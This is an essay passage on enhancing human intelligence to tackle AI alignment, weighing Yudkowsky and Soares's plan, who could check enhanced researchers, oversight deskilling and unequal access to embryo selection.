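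People also learn from AI when it makes them do the work. Education Week's "Is AI Good or Bad for Learning? The Answer Isn't So Simple" (November 2026) describes a Stanford review that found only 52 studies that could test cause and effect. Students generally learned more when AI explained things or set practice than when it did the work for them, though neither use helped consistently. Chess students also played a position better after reading an AI's description of it.

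People who oversee an AI assistant may lose the skill they need to notice that it is wrong. Other skills are often fine to lose, and few people mind that calculators have made them worse at long division. To guard against the more serious loss, a hospital could have its doctors do some examinations without the AI each month, partly for practice and partly to measure whether they are getting worse. A company that relies on AI to review its code could do the same with its engineers. This takes a little time and could begin next week.

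Yudkowsky and Soares object in particular to relying on AI for alignment research. They argue that an AI able to solve a problem that the best human researchers cannot would already be smart enough to be dangerous, and that nobody could check its answer. The second point also applies to their own plan, since somebody would have to check the enhanced researchers' work.

### Who checks the enhanced

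Suppose that in 2065 a team of enhanced researchers announces that it has solved alignment and asks to build a superintelligence. The governments enforcing the halt must decide whether to allow it, but their members cannot follow the proof. Hsu expects ordinary people, living among enhanced humans as well as machines, to be "rapidly losing the ability to comprehend what is going on around them".

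Yudkowsky and Soares rely on the researchers' motives. In *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem*, they say that humans come "pre-aligned", with the same basic drives, and that people have some chance of telling who is kind. They would raise intelligence slowly, choose visibly altruistic people and put them in a well-designed institution. They admit that a power grab is a reasonable worry. History gives some support to both sides, because people have long experience of judging character but have often judged it badly.

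Small steps would also make checking easier. If each group were only slightly more able than the last, every group could examine the work of the one above it and report to the one below. Voters would still have to trust a long chain of people, but they could question many of them, with different careers and loyalties, whereas copies of one AI may all make the same mistake.

A commenter on *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* objects that nobody knows how to make a mind, whether human or AI, much more intelligent while keeping its goals the same. The objection is strongest against implants and emulation, which would change an adult who already has values. Ten experts who merged their thoughts might no longer want what any of them wanted when they volunteered. Embryo selection largely avoids this problem, since the child is somebody the parents could have had anyway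 and has no earlier values to lose. Heavy editing is somewhere in between, because it could produce combinations of genes that no human has ever had.

Unequal access is a smaller worry at first than people often suppose. A rich couple who pay for embryo screening today may gain fewer IQ points for their child than one person's score varies between two sittings of the same test. If later methods added 30 or 40 points, the children of people who could afford them might dominate every profession, and their own children would start further ahead. Governments could pay for everyone to have access, as some already do for IVF. Yudkowsky and Soares could add that their plan needs only enough enhanced people to do the research, but this would leave decisions about everyone's future to a small group whom others could not easily question.

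Selected children would also have to want to become alignment researchers. If one enhanced adult in 200 chose that field, a programme that needed 1,000 researchers would require 200,000 births. The other 199,000 people would choose other careers, and if the halt had ended by then, some of them would work for AI companies.
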